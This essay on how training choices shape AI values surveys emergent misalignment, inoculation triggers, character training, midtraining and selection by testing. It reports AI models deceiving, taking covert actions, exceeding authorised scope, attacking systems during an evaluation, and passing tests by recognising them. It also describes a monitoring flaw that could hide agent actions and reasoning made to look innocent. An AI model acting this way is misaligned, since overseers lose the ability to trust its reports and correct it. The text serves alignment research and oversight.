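The researchers first returned to the dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on it with different seeds gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, as in the original study. When the same questions were framed as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Seven models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the teaching frame.

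Diluting the harmful data had a similar result. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to write the answer as Python text raised the rate to 22.3%. If a designer's target set allows at most 1% misaligned answers, these models on average meet the target on the first test and miss it by a wide margin on the second. The measured robustness therefore depends heavily on whether the tests include that instruction.

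Further training on good examples left much less misalignment than dilution did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Even rare failures can matter in a widely used model.

Inoculation can also leave a model with a trigger. The researchers used a dataset in which 90 answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and about 3,000 others were ordinary. They trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction but did so almost every time with it, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. An instruction to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some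 of the models but led others to claim to be Hitler in up to 90% of their answers.

The small model above behaves similarly. After training with the instruction, $c$ has risen to 6.8, so the bad behaviour is still 99% likely whenever the instruction is used again. A different prompt with half that effect would produce the behaviour about 77% of the time. The wording of the inoculation also matters. A second version suppressed the claim in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the claim back.

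Training instructions may become weaker triggers for misalignment under Anthropic's reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers and these include written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features with supervised fine-tuning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time when the training instruction appeared again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.1 as well, which was misaligned 3.1% of the time with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same answers. These results suggest that reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers, but the researchers did not test it directly.

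### Constitutions and character training

Developers can also train a model on a direct description of the values they want. Anthropic calls its description a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the method and used it to give three small models 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones.

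Each constitution contains about ten first-person statements. A larger model answers a set of questions while following the constitution, and the smaller model learns to prefer these answers to its own. The researchers then fine-tune the smaller model on what it writes about its new character and on conversations it holds with itself.

To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it without saying which. Another model judged which trait it had chosen. After 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

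Different networks became much more alike when they received the same strong training signal, and their preferences moved in the direction the constitution described. This somewhat supports the idea that architecture matters little when the training data are the same. But the model that supplied the example answers also judged the final choices, so some of the agreement could reflect that model's tendencies, a risk of circularity that Maiya and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, many of the traits are matters of style, and a preference for sounding gentle is weaker evidence about values than a choice with real consequences.

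The trained characters held up well under pressure from prompts. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then continued the conversation. A classifier usually recognised the trained character in the second answer, so the character did not depend entirely on the preceding text. The experiment did not test whether the character would survive further training.

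### The effect of later training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how later training affects taught values. Alignment midtraining continues a model's pretraining on documents about the values or rules it should follow, before it learns to act as an assistant. In their experiment, models chose which of five ships to send on a trading route. One group had been trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

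Both groups then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples fit either motive. When the two later conflicted, the models mostly followed the motive from their midtraining documents. The charter group chose the charter's ship 90% of the time, and the profit group chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter group's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit group's from 92% to 46%. This sensitivity persisted even with much more midtraining and appeared in all three main models they tested. In conversation, the two versions of the charter model still endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so an interview would not have revealed the change in their choices.

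Midtraining was also a weak way to teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, those examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. All the models learned those five, even without the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

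The training method also changed how much the charter documents affected choices. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous decisions, the documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points in a version of Google's Gemma 4. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and models with and without the documents mostly chose profit. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest option. In those cases, it still knew the intended values, but that knowledge no longer controlled its choices.

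These results do not show that a full commercial constitution would fail in the same way. The charter was fictional, the assistant training was short, and companies may reinforce the same values at every later stage. OpenAI's mixture of value-related conversations and ordinary reinforcement learning, described earlier, made some traits more persistent. But Jose and Stastny cite work from OpenAI in which the benefits of alignment midtraining often disappeared after further training. A developer who wants these values to last should check the later data for examples that reward something else.

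### Predictable and unpredictable effects

The effects of a design choice are most predictable when training directly demonstrates the behaviour that the test measures. They are harder to predict when the model must generalize to a different kind of situation, such as from cheating on code to framing a colleague. In the table, "predictable" refers to the direction of an effect, not its exact size.

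| Design choice | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable direction** | | |
| Examples that clearly show the wanted choice | Models learn to make that choice | Three main models in Baines and colleagues |
| Character training from a constitution | Preferences move towards the described traits | Three models and 11 characters in Maiya and colleagues |
| Permission during supervised fine-tuning | Less misalignment on ordinary prompts | Several datasets and model families, though triggers can remain |
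| **Varies between models or runs** | | |
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment in some models | Two of 12 open models affected with both seeds |
| Exploitable rewards | From strong broad misalignment to almost none | Four studies with different models and tasks |
| Permission during reinforcement learning | A large benefit in two studies and none in a third | Different models and environments |
| **Tested in one main experiment** | | |
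| Documents that permit reward hacking in advance | More misalignment after hacking | One model, with four runs |
| Reinforcement learning instead of imitation after midtraining | Weaker influence from the charter | One model |

Even the predictable effects have been tested in only a few runs. Inoculation against the Hitler persona, one of the better-tested cases, was run with ten seeds and failed to suppress the persona in one. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

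## Developers as a second selection process

Developers train a model, watch how it behaves, and revise the training design or discard the model if they dislike what they see. They would soon abandon a design that produced an openly hostile assistant in every run. The perturbation distribution that matters in practice therefore covers the designs developers keep, and value formation could be much more robust across those than across every design they might try. How much more robust depends on which failures developers can detect.

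### Byrnes's argument and Chan's replies

Lawrence Chan expected sophisticated agents to do something like reward hacking, because training selects for high reward. Steven Byrnes replied that this describes only what happens within a training run. In his view, programmers form an outer loop around the run, and because they don't want reward hacking, they will choose the architecture and training method to avoid it, at least if avoiding it is straightforward and they can get feedback. Even if cheating would earn the most reward, they will try to set up the run so that training never finds the cheat.

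Chan called this a decent objection and gave three replies:

1. The shard-theory claim he was criticising did not depend on developers stopping training early. Byrnes's point would be much stronger in defence of a narrower claim, that agents trained to convergence may well care about reward but nobody will train them for that long.
2. Programmers need some measure to decide when to stop or which run to keep. That measure is a second proxy for what they want, so the whole process still selects for a high total on the two proxies.
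3. Some developers may not use a separate measure at all. Training directly on the measure that will judge the result usually gives the best score on it.

The second reply weakens Byrnes's argument the most. Suppose one group of human raters supplies the reward and another decides which finished model to release. If neither group can spot subtle lies, the outer loop will not remove models that tell them.

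Turner objected that stopping a run is mechanically very different from training on a second reward. A developer who only uses the second measure to choose between runs never pushes the network's parameters towards a higher score on it. The choice is also weak, since picking one of 12 seeds supplies at most $\log_2 12$, or fewer than four, bits of selection. If each run has a probability $q$ of producing an agent with some property, then

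$$\Pr[\text{at least one of } n \text{ agents has it}] \le nq$$

If one training run in 10,000 produces an agent that is good at fooling a particular test, a developer who chooses among 12 runs will get such an agent at most 12 times in 10,000. The same limit applies to good properties, so the developer is unlikely to find an agent with the intended values if training almost never produces one.

Turner is right about a single choice among a few runs, but developers make many choices. A hundred decisions between two options, all guided by the same measure, could supply up to 100 bits. Chan's reply therefore becomes stronger as a company keeps revising its methods against the same tests. One commenter proposed an experiment to measure the effect. Researchers would treat one reward model as the true standard and train two others on separate samples of its judgements. They would train an agent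 with one of these two models, use the other to decide when to stop training, and then evaluate the agent against the true standard.

Byrnes also denied that training ever converges in the real world, because there is always more to discover. He avoids cocaine because he knows it would change what he wants. Developers might keep an immature agent away from ways of tampering with its reward until it too understands enough to avoid them. Chan still thought reward hacking quite likely by default, though "nowhere near inevitable".

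Later events have favoured Chan. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says reward hacking has grown substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI certainly did not want this to happen. Byrnes had said his argument depended on the problem being straightforward to avoid, and apparently it is not. The outer loop may still be useful, since models might have behaved worse if developers had not tried to prevent reward hacking.

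*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow outer process, driven by real outcomes such as death in evolution or bankruptcy in markets, keeps a fast but possibly misguided inner process in check. Developers also act as an outer loop, but they mostly select agents on test results, which are themselves proxies. The real outcomes come after release, which could be too late to correct a mistake if the agent is very powerful.

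### The arithmetic of selection by testing

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents, and half of them are sound, meaning they have the intended values. The developer runs an alignment test, which looks for behaviour such as lying or exceeding instructions, and keeps the agents that pass. If 95% of the sound agents and 20% of the unsound ones pass, the developer keeps 475 sound agents and 100 unsound ones, so 83% of the agents kept are sound. If 80% of the unsound agents pass, the developer keeps 400 of them, and only 54% of the agents kept are sound, barely more than the 50% expected without a test.

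In general, let $\rho$ be the robustness of the pipeline, which here is the share of sound agents before testing. Let $a$ be the pass rate of sound agents and $b$ the pass rate of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr[\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{\rho a}{\rho a + (1-\rho)\,b}$$

The table keeps $a$ at 95% and shows the share of passing agents that are sound.

| Sound before testing | If 20% of unsound agents pass | If 80% of unsound agents pass |
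|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 83% | 54% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% |

Even with the better test, a developer is unlikely to end up with a sound agent if the pipeline almost never produces one. When the pipeline produces a sound agent 90% of the time, the worse test still leaves the developer with one in 91% of cases, mostly because few agents were unsound before testing.

A high pass rate means little if nobody knows how much misaligned behaviour the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test that catches 60% of misaligned behaviour with the same pass rate on a test that catches 99%. If these figures are applied to whole agents, and sound agents always pass, the weaker test's result means that 5% of all agents are unsound and 2% are unsound but pass. With the stronger test, only about 0.03% are unsound but pass. Researchers can estimate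 the catch rate by testing models built with known flaws, although unplanned flaws may be harder to find than the ones researchers think to plant.

The calculation also assumes that the developer only filters agents with the test and does not train on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why this matters with an example in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, while 90% of aligned models pass the test and 90% of misaligned ones fail. A developer who discards each failure and tries another idea ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and a small change to the network is enough for a misaligned model to pass while staying misaligned, training will probably make that change and the chance of alignment will stay at about 10%.

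The essay compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob advertises the sentence on a poster, so anyone can look up the translation before reaching him.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that essay, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. Developers train on some proxies and hold others in reserve, and each choice affects how well they can measure the result. In the pipeline where half the agents are sound and 20% of the unsound ones pass, 83% of the agents that pass the filter are sound. If training on the test raised $b$, the pass rate of unsound agents, to 80%, it would also have to raise the share of sound agents from 50% to 80% to match that 83%. Training on a test can therefore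 be worthwhile only if it changes the agents' values a great deal, not merely their answers.

Retraining after each failure is less effective if alignment methods tend to succeed or fail together. One commenter on the original essay expects this, because alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. Suppose these cases are equally likely, and that 90% of runs produce sound agents in the easy case and 10% in the hard one. The average is still 50%, but a developer with the better test who keeps training new agents until one passes will get a sound agent 98% of the time in the easy case and 35% in the hard case. This comes to 66% overall, compared with 83% if the chance were 50% in both cases.

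The earlier failures are evidence about which case holds. If three agents fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth is sound is about 36%. A developer who announces the pass without the failures leaves out most of what an outsider needs to judge the result.

### Why unsound agents pass

A test that resembles training may not expose an unsound agent, just as CoinRun's original levels did not expose the agents that had learned to run to the right. Turner's discussion with Chan includes a comparison with hiring a dog-sitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but cannot watch what the others do alone in the house. The interview helps only to the extent that candidates who would steal when alone also steal in front of the owner.

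Repeated revision against the same tests has a similar effect. Suppose that after each failure a developer adjusts the agent in a way that leaves its values alone but gives it a fresh 20% chance of passing. The chance that an unsound agent passes within seven attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 79\%$$

The developer started with the better test but has, in effect, ended up with the worse one. In practice, revisions may also improve the agent's values, but a pass on the old test doesn't show whether the values improved or the flaws became harder to detect. New tests help if they can catch flaws that the old ones missed. To find out whether they can, researchers could take models with planted flaws, train them against a single detection method, and measure how much worse other methods become at catching the bad behaviour that remains.

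An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. If an unsound agent recognises three tests in four and behaves well in all of those, and passes 20% of the rest, its pass rate is

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 80\%$$

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported evidence of this problem. They trained OpenAI's o3 to consider a set of principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes it isn't being tested, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

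### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds, among other things, and held back a larger reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. A higher threshold should reject more unsound models. But if the new alignment training resembles the tests, it will also help unsound models pass, so the two changes may partly offset each other.

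OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra and similar models must go through a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before employees may use them. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI found it more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope.

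In a different test, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A more capable model may complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt and fail, so this is not clear evidence that Astra has worse values. But it does show that a favourable result on one set of tests may not carry over to another. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing general conclusions about alignment from tests of mundane use.

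The clearest case of selection came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

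This supports Byrnes, because a developer saw unwanted behaviour and gave up a planned release. But the tests came after training had produced the behaviour, and they do not explain it. Mint describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult. Its values may have been at fault, if it had come to value finishing the task above obeying the user, or it may just have been poor at judging what it had permission to do.

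Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning, which would revise the existing model rather than produce an independent new one. If a later version passes the tests that this one failed, the pass will be weaker evidence of sound values than a pass at the first attempt, unless OpenAI also uses tests that played no part in the revision.

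As a matter of policy, OpenAI aims to hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that help to set its reward. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and monitors can read it for evidence of misbehaviour. If the reward also depended on this reasoning, the model could learn to make it look innocent while behaving as before.

The policy has failed at times. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of training runs where some graders had access to the chain of thought of several recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agrees with the analysis. Even so, eWeek reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before, despite its better results on alignment evaluations.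 If reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, developers will have to rely more on tests of behaviour, which an unsound agent can pass by recognising that it is being tested.

Monitoring has other gaps too, and a developer cannot select against behaviour that never appears in its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October, after a further pause in September. It also describes a pilot review by Redwood and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

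OpenAI has since made its selection more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The company also acknowledged that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it runs models in isolated environments during research. OpenAI therefore allows for the possibility that a model with the wrong values will pass its selection.

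### Several developers

Developers apply different standards. In mid-August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Whether such differences make the world safer depends partly on how correlated the developers' failures are.

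Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a model with the wrong values. They succeed or fail together if they all use the same methods and only a flaw in those methods can cause failure, but each can fail separately if their methods are unrelated.

| | Same methods | Unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 10% | 41% |
| All five fail | 10% | 0.001% |

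The expected number of developers that fail is 0.5 in both columns. Unrelated methods are better if sound models can contain the damage done by an unsound one, because at least some models will almost certainly be sound. If a single unsound model is enough to cause a catastrophe, shared methods are better. Real developers fall between these two cases. They train on much of the same public text and borrow published techniques such as inoculation prompting and character training, but their reward functions and later training differ.

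The same reasoning applies to tests, except that independent tests are most valuable when a failure at one company can stop a release at another. Suppose that a common flaw has given all five models the wrong values, and that each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent and each developer looks only at its own result, the chance that at least one of them releases an unsound model is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If they all rely on one shared test, the chance is 20%. If they keep separate tests but share failures, and all hold back when any of them finds the flaw, an unsound model is released only if all five tests miss it. The chance of that is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. It would be hard to get competitors to agree to this arrangement.
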